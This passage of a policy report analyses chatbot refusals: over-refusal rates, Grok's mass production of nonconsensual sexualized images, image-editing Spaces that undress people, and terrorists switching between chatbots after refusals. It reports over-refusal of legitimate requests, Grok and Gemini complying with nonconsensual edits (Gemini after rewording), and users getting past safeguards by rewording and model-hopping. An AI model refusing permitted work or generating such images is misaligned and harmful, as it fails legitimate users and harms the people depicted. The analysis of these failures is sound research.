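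The Oversight Board can't tell why the models behaved this way. They may have learned the pattern from their training data, or developers may have caused it by training them to be cautious. Direct government pressure is also possible, but the results don't demonstrate it. The language of the request may matter too. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story about the Board's findings, also describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

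The Board tested the models through cloud services with the optional filters off, so people who use the companies' own apps may get different answers. Developers have also released newer models since March. The study is still good evidence that the tested models treated the same request differently depending on whom it criticized, because the requests differed only in their target and place.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

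Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about poisons, and 1% of them intend harm. Chatbot A refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the legitimate ones, while chatbot B refuses 85% and 1%. In a test with only harmful requests, A looks clearly better. In actual use, A stops 1,000 more harmful requests than B but refuses about 188,000 more people with legitimate questions, such as nurses, novelists and worried parents.

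Which policy is better depends on what the harmful answers could lead to. If one of those 1,000 people could kill thousands with the answer, A's extra refusals may be justified. If the answers only repeat what is printed on a bottle's label, B is better. A developer should therefore accept more over-refusal on some subjects than on others, and a single over-refusal rate for all subjects doesn't show whether the developer does this.

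Chatbots also differ in how often they direct users to help. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, Claude's website offered a crisis line or similar help in 11 of 12 conversations about self-harm, ChatGPT's in 6 and Gemini's in 5. Meta AI's filter ended 10 of its 12. The researchers describe Meta AI's low number of referrals as the result of a filter working as intended. That is too generous, because a blocked conversation doesn't direct a teenager in distress to other help. Offering help isn't enough either, since in three of the 49 self-harm conversations in which a chatbot offered it, the chatbot also produced the harmful content.

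A chatbot can be too willing to answer some questions on a subject and too hesitant about others. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a 2025 study of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions, while the chatbots hesitated over questions from people looking for therapeutic help. If ChatGPT had refused more often overall, it might have been safer on the high-risk questions but less useful to people looking for help.

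Steel and colleagues justify measuring only harmful answers by arguing that competition largely corrects over-refusal. A chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't, they say, whereas no comparable force pushes companies toward safety. The Oversight Board's results cast doubt on the claim about over-refusal. People who want a flyer against the Thai king are a tiny share of any company's customers, so losing them costs almost nothing. Many users also don't know that another chatbot would have helped, particularly if the first one claims to have a general rule. The claim about safety is overstated too, because lawsuits and bad publicity put some pressure on companies. OpenAI and Meta both told reporters about improvements when CCDH published its findings.

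A more useful test would pair each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject, repeat every request several times, and report the refusal rate for each type of request and the seriousness of the harmful answers. Developers could then see whether a lower rate of harmful answers came from better judgment or only from more refusals.

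## Grok and requests to undress people in photographs

The tests in the previous section used requests for text, but many chatbots can also edit pictures. At the end of 2025, Grok began undressing people in photographs when users of X asked it to. Elon Musk controls both X and Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceXSI). Rival chatbots refused nearly identical requests, but two later tests make the contrast between one lax company and several careful ones less clear.

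### What happened on X

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering photos with Grok, according to Newswav. A user could take a picture from a stranger's post and ask Grok to show the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok would publish the result on X. Reuters reviewed public requests of this kind in early January and found at least 21 that Grok had fully complied with, according to Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos*. Most of the targets were young women.

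X first responded by warning users in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January it limited the feature to paying users. North Edinburgh News' *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports that the UK's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" that paying users could still undress people in images. Payment details may make offenders easier to trace, but they don't protect the person in the picture. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people.

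### How many images Grok made

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. CCDH, which also ran the test with the supposed teenage attackers, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, used AI to help classify them, and applied the share it found to be sexualized (12,995, or 65%) to the total. Its estimate for women alone was almost two million, which is closer to the Times's figure than the percentages suggest.

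CCDH's estimate of about 23,000 images of children is less precise. It is based on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some ages. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That overstates the finding, because the true number could be lower and the category includes children in bikinis, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

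CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the three million images may show people who don't exist, or adults who wanted such pictures of themselves, so the number of victims is unknown.

X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Unlike Facebook after the Christchurch attack, X already knew that the images had been posted from a single account, Grok's own.

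### What Grok still did after the restrictions

The January restrictions stopped Grok from generating sexualized images in public posts on X. X also announced further limits in unspecified places "where such content is illegal". Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of what Grok would still produce. Nine reporters, six men and three women, gave Grok photos of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented.

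The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) from 14 to 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporter had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 had said the images would be used to degrade them. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything in between. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

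In the 24 cases where Grok didn't comply, it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In the rest, it gave no answer, showed a generic error message or produced pictures of different people. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

The reporters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every request and usually warned against making such images without consent.

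This is strong evidence that Grok was much more permissive, but it doesn't show that the other three were safe. The Reuters reporters told the chatbots that the person had not consented, which a real abuser has no reason to mention, and they did not ask any of the chatbots for full nudity or explicit sex acts. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) cites a December 2025 WIRED report that users were getting Gemini and ChatGPT to make bikini pictures from photos of fully clothed women.

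### Why Grok complied

The company's rules for users explain only part of the difference. Grok's terms of service already prohibited some of the images of children, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. The rules are less clear about pictures of adults. SpaceXSI's current policy prohibits pornographic likenesses of people, but a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as pornographic.

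The instructions xAI gave the model probably mattered more. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and to treat words such as "teenage" as not necessarily meaning that someone was underage. Developers' rules for their models are generally broader than their rules for users, as Klyman noted, but the reverse seems to have been true at xAI, at least for sexual images.

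Telling a model to assume good intent can be reasonable, because it reduces over-refusal. But that instruction can't justify helping someone who has just said they want to humiliate a colleague.

Poor detection doesn't explain the Reuters results well, because the reporters told Grok what was wrong with each request. A developer can also train its model to refuse to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, without having to find out whether the person has consented. X stopped most of the public posting of these images within weeks, so it could have done so earlier. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That could help explain why nobody prevented the problem before launch, but the company chose how many people to employ.

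Incentives explain more. xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. Virginia and Oregon allege that executives deliberately allowed sexual deepfakes in order to increase Grok's market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites.

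SpaceXSI says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. That doesn't fit the Reuters test well, since the reporters mostly just asked for what they wanted. But the states' lawsuits rely heavily on news reports, so they add little independent evidence about what executives intended, and haste could also explain the weak safeguards. The company clearly used Grok's permissiveness to attract customers and restricted it after a public outcry, but there is still no proof that anyone at the company wanted these particular images.

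### Investigations and penalties

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and the Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions.

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a case on 12 January and can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. It is therefore investigating the platform where the images spread but not the company that built the tool. Ofcom also warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. That limit matters because Virginia alleges that people could still make such images with Grok's separate app and website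 after X restricted the public account.

According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts without age verification could sometimes see restricted pornography, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom has not yet issued provisional findings.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. It had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the week an EU ban on undressing tools took effect. The DSA requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The €120 million fine the EU imposed on X in late 2025 was for earlier infringements (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives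 du réseau social X*, 2026).

In the United States, California's attorney general ordered xAI on 16 January to stop creating and distributing such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Attorneys general from 35 states also wrote to the company. A class action followed a week later, and Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation, and both states say Grok can still produce nonconsensual sexual images. Both cases were unresolved on 2 December (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026).

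Eleven months after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had penalized X for them. Grok gained users within days, so a fine a year or more later gives a company little reason to delay a popular feature until it is safe.

### Religious clothing

In October 2026 the Guardian tested ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude after a far-right French politician, Julien Odoul, posted a photo of a real Muslim woman altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The Guardian gave the chatbots pictures of people who did not exist. Claude can't edit images but said it would not remove someone's hijab. The table combines the other results from Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) and SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). A dash means neither account gives a result.

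| Requested change | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a woman's hijab | Complied | Complied | Complied after rewording |
| Remove a Sikh man's turban | Complied | – | Complied after rewording |
| Remove a nun's habit | Complied | – | Complied |
| Remove a woman's dress | Refused | Refused, but offered underwear or a "partial reveal" | – |

ChatGPT's stated reason was that removing a dress exposes the body, while removing a hijab changes a head covering. Its later reply included the concession that exposing a woman's hair can seriously violate her privacy or religious practice. The Oversight Board's test showed that chatbots' explanations of their own behavior can be wrong, but ChatGPT's stated reason matches the results.

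ChatGPT and Grok therefore treated these requests in much the same way, although they had differed sharply in January. Both seemed to protect people from nudity more than from edits they hadn't agreed to. A rule about nudity is easier to apply because software can detect bare skin in a picture, but not whether the person agreed to the edit. It also lets users change a hat or a hairstyle without proving consent. But it doesn't protect some people who are seriously harmed. A Muslim writer has sued X over Grok images that showed her without her hijab, according to Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*.

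The Guardian's test was small, and the systems might treat photos of real people differently. But Gemini's first refusal mentioned real people's consent, so it apparently treated the woman as a real person, and it still made the edit after the request was reworded.

### Open models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models. It also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that let anyone use a model in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest in June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the subject, and seven of the models complied.

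The researchers also had a language model read the code of the most-liked Spaces across 14 kinds of task. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, so its written rule is not the problem.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people asked for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A model classified 73% of them as sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. About 7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor.

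It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. They deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so a few people who kept rewording a failed request could account for many of the 1,081 requests. People who want ordinary edits may also prefer better-known products. Nobody knows how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

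Even if every large developer refused to undress people in photographs, anyone who found these Spaces could still do it for free and without technical skill. The large developers' refusals would still matter, because few people will come across a Space by chance, whereas Grok was built into a social network and published its pictures there. But an agreement that included only OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI would leave tools like these Spaces available.

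Hugging Face could narrow it because the company runs these Spaces on its own infrastructure and can check pictures before users receive them. Free software for this exists, and the few Spaces that check their output typically use it. Hugging Face had earlier told reporters that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and encouraged people to report it, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Two days after AI Forensics published its findings, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) asked Hugging Face how it had reviewed such tools before they became public.

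An automatic check would also block some consensual adult images and would miss edits that remove a hijab. People with the right hardware could still download the models and run them without any check.

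## What people do after one company refuses them

People refused by ChatGPT or Gemini can turn to the free image editors on Hugging Face, but the availability of these editors doesn't show how many people do. The movement of refused or banned users to another company is called *displacement*. People usually lose more by moving between social media sites than between AI services, because a forum that moves to a new website leaves most of its potential readers behind, while someone who wants an answer from a chatbot doesn't need readers.

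### Two communities that left Reddit

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two Reddit forums that moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald supported Donald Trump, and its members often harassed his opponents. r/Incels was for men who believed they would always be lonely because of their looks, and it promoted anti-feminist ideas. Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting, and it banned the forum four months later. Leading members of both forums set up the new websites and encouraged other members to move there.

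The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before each move and the 120 days after it. They fitted one straight line to the daily figures before the move and another to the figures after it, and measured the effect as the gap between the two lines on the day of the move. They left out 15 days on either side, because many people chose new usernames when they arrived and would have looked like newcomers.

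The first three rows below show these estimates and also give each fall as a percentage of the daily average before the move. The last two rows are simple totals from the data.

| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in newcomers per day | 78 (30%) | 215 (150%) |
| Fall in active users per day | 4,774 (65%) | 777 (116%) |
| Fall in posts per day | 14,416 (55%) | 2,651 (73%) |
| Users who posted, before and after | 80,002 and 38,510 | 18,088 and 2,270 |
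| Posts, before and after | 2.95 million and 2.67 million | 358,000 and 411,000 |

The fall can exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing quickly when Reddit banned it. The estimate compares the new site with the level the forum was on track to reach, which was well above its earlier average.

The totals are less encouraging than the daily estimates. Over the full 120 days, The_Donald's members wrote only about 10% fewer posts than before, and the Incels members wrote 15% more. These totals probably overstate the new sites' usual activity, because they include the burst of activity around each move and, for The_Donald, a surge after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. In both sets of figures, far fewer people took part, and those who did posted more often. The bans clearly reduced the number of people involved, but their effect on how much these communities wrote is less certain.

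Matching usernames also gives a rough estimate of how many people moved. The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 on both the Incels subreddit and its new site. If the same name means the same person, at least 11% of The_Donald's recent posters and 2% of the Incels posters followed their community. If every user of the new sites had been a recent poster, the shares would be 48% and 13%. So most recent posters in these forums did not start posting on the new site within four months.

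Those who kept their usernames had been unusually active on Reddit. After the move, they posted less, by about 43% for The_Donald and 31% for Incels on average. The higher number of posts per user was therefore due to which users moved, not to people becoming more active. The most active quarter cut their posting the most, to about 25% of its earlier level, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. Chance explains some of this, since people who post unusually often over four months will probably post less in the next four.

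The researchers also used Perspective to check for changes in hostile language in posts that mentioned something the community was fixated on, such as leftists for The_Donald or feminism for Incels. On The_Donald's new site, the share of these posts that scored as toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 2%, and then gradually declined. The share did not change significantly for Incels.

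Among The_Donald users whom the researchers could match, the toxic share rose by about 32%, so the increase didn't come only from a more hostile group choosing to move. Matched users also used hostile words slightly more often, by 8% in The_Donald and 10% in Incels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit's moderation was gone. If so, some members may already have held the same views on Reddit but held back from expressing them.

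It is hard to know whether fewer but more hostile posts are an improvement, and the researchers leave the question open. A rough calculation for The_Donald can show either a fall or a rise in toxic posts. If the toxic share of all posts rose as much as it did in the posts the researchers examined, the daily estimates imply about 36% fewer toxic posts just after the move. The 120-day totals imply 28% more, but that is too high because the toxic share was falling during those months. Neither figure measures how many people read the posts. Posts on Reddit could reach people who would never visit a separate website, and cutting off that reach is probably the main reason the bans were worthwhile.

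Earlier research on bans within Reddit supports a similar conclusion. After Reddit banned several forums in 2015, the users who stayed used much less hate speech, and rival sites struggled to offer the same variety of communities, according to studies that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues review. But their own study covers only two communities, and only the sites their leaders chose. Other members may have gone to Gab or 4chan, or stayed on Reddit. An older Reddit forum, r/Braincels, reportedly became popular after the r/Incels ban, until Reddit banned it too. A ban that scatters people across private channels could have quite different effects that would be much harder to measure.

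The results suggest that if a platform is going to ban a community, it should act early. Both communities grew more slowly after they left Reddit, so if Reddit had banned either one a year sooner, fewer members would have moved with it.

### A refused plan that went ahead

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who apparently carried on after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model, and it banned the account.

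This is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears, because the user's original request already contained a plan with six elements, including negative comments about Takaichi, complaints about the cost of living and anger at US tariffs. Five of the six reappeared in the status report. The operators may have carried out their own plan, and OpenAI does not say that another model improved it.

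But they may have had another model available. In another document, the user claimed that teams in the same province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not confirm this, but if it is true, no company could have cut off the teams' access to those models. In threat reports from February and October 2025, OpenAI had already described users from China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

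The campaign against Takaichi seems to have achieved very little. OpenAI found a small number of posts with the campaign's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv. None of the related YouTube videos had more than four views by late November, most of the posts on X and Pixiv had no engagement, and the most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, because by the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

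Those removals probably did more to limit the campaign than ChatGPT's refusal. Another case in the same document supports this. A user connected to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven posts in response to a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57, so audience size mattered much more than the quality of the text. An influence operation can replace the AI model that writes its posts more easily than it can replace accounts with many followers.

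The wider effort may have done harm despite the low view counts. The same user described harassment of Chinese dissidents at home and abroad, and claimed that some had become less active or given up. The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, but OpenAI matched several of the claims to activity it found online and warns against taking them lightly.

ChatGPT treated the user inconsistently. It refused to help plan the campaign but edited the status reports, which arguably helped the same organization do its work. But without the editing requests, OpenAI would not have known that the campaign had gone ahead. An operator who switched entirely to another model after the first refusal would have left no such evidence. Companies can therefore report mostly cases in which the user came back, and users probably switch entirely more often than those reports suggest.

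### Boko Haram and six AI systems

Most research on terrorists' use of AI relies on what they post online, which is largely propaganda. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, instead interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Juelich's study came out in July 2026 and, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, included 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from the movement's two main factions. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich says that few researchers have done such interviews because building enough trust took almost a decade of work on the group.

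The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. All six developers' usage policies prohibit the promotion of terrorism, so none of their written rules allowed what Boko Haram wanted. Any gap it could exploit would have been in what the systems refused in practice.

The interviewees said they had used AI to identify captured weapons, make explosives more powerful, plan attacks and review them afterward. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that both factions had set up special units of five to 20 people for this work. The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several systems, with help from contacts linked to Islamic State. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the systems themselves and passed their questions to a commander or the unit.

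AI systems sometimes refused these requests, but the former members described the refusals as manageable. HSToday reports that trained users could get around restrictions, ask outside trainers for help and move between accounts. The group also seems to have moved between companies. ASIS International reports that if one model refused, members could often get what they wanted from another. The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* says members used the systems interchangeably, and quotes Daniel Byman, a terrorism expert at Georgetown University, as saying that terrorist groups were "mixing and matching" systems to avoid safeguards.

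There is stronger evidence that the group was persistent than that differences between companies mattered. If trained users could eventually get an answer from the system that had refused them, they didn't need a more permissive one. Having accounts with several companies is also weak evidence, since many people use different chatbots for different tasks. To show that the group exploited differences between companies, one would need to know which requests each system refused and where the members took them next.

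Juelich acknowledges that the study has other limits. It relies on former members' memories, and most of them could not have checked which answers came from which system. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and that one person could also speak about 2025. The companies have since replaced the models used then and say their safeguards have improved.

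The problem may not have gone away. In Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 test, models still helped with many terrorist requests. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research that found a significant increase during 2025 in documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools, though this could partly reflect wider use of AI in general. DW reports that people who monitor extremist channels on Telegram have seen members share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, so ordinary extremists may also have access to paid systems.

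Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, and that AI then helped it learn to send as few as 20. The commanders might have learned this from their losses without AI. The claims about explosives are more worrying, because a small technical correction can make a bomb much deadlier and is harder to work out by common sense.

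Some of the requests would also have been hard to refuse. Former members said they had used AI to learn how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, but a chatbot that refused to discuss motorcycle jumps would mostly be refusing hobbyists. Juelich also distinguishes such requests from the questions about explosives, which Juelich argues safeguards should have stopped.

Google disputes the study's implications for Gemini. It told The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google may be right about the responses its experts saw, but its finding doesn't cover the other five systems. A group that combines answers from several systems also doesn't need any single answer to be complete. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people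 can misuse several models together even when each is safe on its own.

In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich argues that strong safeguards at one company are good but don't make society safer if other companies don't care, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". Anthropic made a milder claim to the newspaper, that no single company can counter these threats alone. Juelich's claim, unlike Anthropic's, implies that a careful company's safeguards achieve almost nothing until its least careful competitor improves.

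### How much the most permissive system matters

A simple calculation shows when that is true. Suppose there are five AI systems. Four of them refuse 90% of a certain kind of harmful request, and the fifth refuses 50%. A person takes one request to all five. The chance that at least one complies is

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 67%.

Now suppose that the four careful developers improve from 90% to 99%. Each has eliminated nine tenths of its failures, but the person's chance of success only falls to 52%. If the fifth developer had improved from 50% to 90% instead and the others had done nothing, the chance would have fallen to 41%. All five would have to reach 99% to bring it below 5%.

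By this calculation, Juelich's statement is too optimistic. Someone who tries all five systems gets 67% of requests answered, more than the 50% that the weakest one accepts, because the careful systems sometimes mistakenly accept requests that the weakest one refuses. Even if each of the five refused 90% of requests, someone who tried them all would succeed 41% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the systems' refusals are independent, people switch freely, and every system is equally capable. The table shows what happens when each assumption is wrong. All the numbers are invented.

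| Situation | Careful systems refuse 90% | Careful systems refuse 99% |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 67% | 52% |
| The systems make mistakes on the same requests | 50% | 50% |
| The systems make mistakes on different requests | 90% | 54% |
| Only 30% of refused people try elsewhere | 27% | 16% |
| The permissive system's answers are usable one time in five | 41% | 14% |

In the second row, the careful systems comply only with requests that the permissive one also accepts. Asking them adds nothing, so the chance of success stays at 50% however strict they become. Juelich's statement is exactly right only in this case. In the third row, no two systems comply with the same request, so the chance of success is the sum of each system's chance of complying.

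Real systems' refusals probably fall somewhere between independence and complete overlap. Judging by Tech Against Terrorism's results, developers have concentrated on the same well-known dangers, such as explosives. Suppose half of the requests concern well-known dangers and half concern obscure ones. The careful systems refuse all of the first kind and 80% of the second, while the permissive system refuses 80% and 20%. Their average refusal rates are still 90% and 50%, but the person would now succeed with 20% of the requests about well-known dangers and 92% of the obscure ones, or 56% overall instead of 67%.

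The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts at one company. If a system refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 41%, the same as for one attempt at each of five such systems. In the audit by Steel and colleagues, repeated attempts at the same goal often gave different results, so some of this happens in practice. Making a system give the same answer every time would therefore reduce the problem, even if its average refusal rate stayed the same.

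Most people probably don't try five systems. In the fourth row of the table, everyone starts with one of the careful systems, and only 30% of those it refuses try the other four. Overall success is 27%, and stricter safeguards cut it to 16%, a reduction of about two fifths. With free switching, the same safeguards reduce success by less than a quarter.

The 30% is a guess. The Reddit study suggests that between 2% and 48% of recent posters followed their community, but opening another chatbot is much more attractive than joining a new forum without most of the old readers. The share must also depend heavily on who is asking. Boko Haram's units had paid accounts with several companies and people whose job was to use them, so switching took them very little effort. A teenager who asks about weapons in a moment of anger may well give up or calm down after one refusal. So while a permissive competitor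 exists, a careful company's safeguards work mainly against less organized people.

**Equal capability.** A system that accepts a request may still give a useless answer. If only one in five of the permissive system's answers is usable, it helps with 10% of requests instead of 50%. Stricter safeguards at the four careful companies then cut the chance of success from 41% to 14%, a reduction of about two thirds. When only the best systems can do a task, their developers control most of the risk and can't reasonably argue that someone else would have helped anyway.

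If permissive systems' answers become more reliable, this protection won't last, because the 14% will rise toward 52%. It also doesn't stop people from getting help with easy requests, and much of what former Boko Haram members described was fairly ordinary troubleshooting. A covert campaign like the one against Takaichi mainly needs short posts in passable Japanese, which a modest open-weight model can probably write.

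The calculation also leaves out the consequences of a refusal. Someone who asks five companies for bomb instructions gives each one a chance to notice and close their account. This helps more if the companies warn one another.

### When a second company is the right answer

The same arithmetic also helps people whom a chatbot has wrongly refused. Suppose the four careful systems each refuse 20% of legitimate medical questions and the permissive one refuses 1%. If the refusals are independent, all five systems would refuse a nurse's question only about once in 60,000 questions. This kind of policy difference does the public no harm and corrects the careful companies' mistakes.

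But the nurse has to keep trying after being refused. If only 30% of people do, 14% of those who start with a careful system will leave without an answer that another company would almost certainly have given them.

Because people can switch to another company after a refusal, a strict policy is less fair in practice than it looks in a test. Determined people are more likely to get past a refusal, and a group with trained staff and several subscriptions is more determined than a nurse with a quick question between patients. If people with bad intentions switch more often, a refusal that both groups receive will stop a larger share of the legitimate users than of the dangerous ones. A developer can reduce this harm by making fewer mistaken refusals, or by telling people that the limit is its own and, when the subject isn't dangerous, that they may find help elsewhere.

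For some requests, people can get help only from a more permissive company. Judging by the Oversight Board's test, a Thai exile who asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a flyer criticizing the king and was refused could have gotten one from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash. If every developer had adopted the strictest policy, the exile could have turned only to an open-weight model.

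## How companies and governments could coordinate

When each AI developer decides alone what to refuse, someone who wants to build a bomb can try one company's chatbot after another until a company makes a mistake. But if every developer refused whatever the strictest one refuses, the Thai exile in the last section would have no company's chatbot to turn to. Companies can coordinate without adopting identical rules by warning one another about threats, running the same tests on their models, or agreeing on a *common minimum*, a small set of prohibitions that every company enforces while setting its own rules beyond them. Governments can also write prohibitions into law.

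| Form | What companies have in common | Who decides what to refuse or remove | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Information about threats and users | Each company | Yearly counts at best |
| Tests | The same requests | Each company | Scores and methods, if the testers publish them |
| Voluntary prohibitions | A promise to prevent the same harm | The companies that sign | The promise, and any progress reports |
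| Law | A legal duty | Legislators, regulators and courts | The law and decisions under it |

### Warnings between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the six companies signed an agreement to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes.

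Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, that works on questions about nerve agents. Anthropic can send the prompt to OpenAI, which can test it on its own models and train them to resist it. Neither company has to change its usage policy. Sharing jailbreaks this way helps against people who try several systems in turn, because they benefit whenever one system has a weakness that the others have already fixed.

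The agreement is deliberately narrow. Members could probably share a jailbreak that Boko Haram used, but the agreement doesn't clearly cover a user whom one company banned for planning an ordinary shooting. Two makers of popular chatbots, DeepSeek and the company behind Grok, are not members. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other companies.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards. The update doesn't give the number of warnings or fixes, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has achieved. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish yearly totals of warnings and fixes without helping an attacker.

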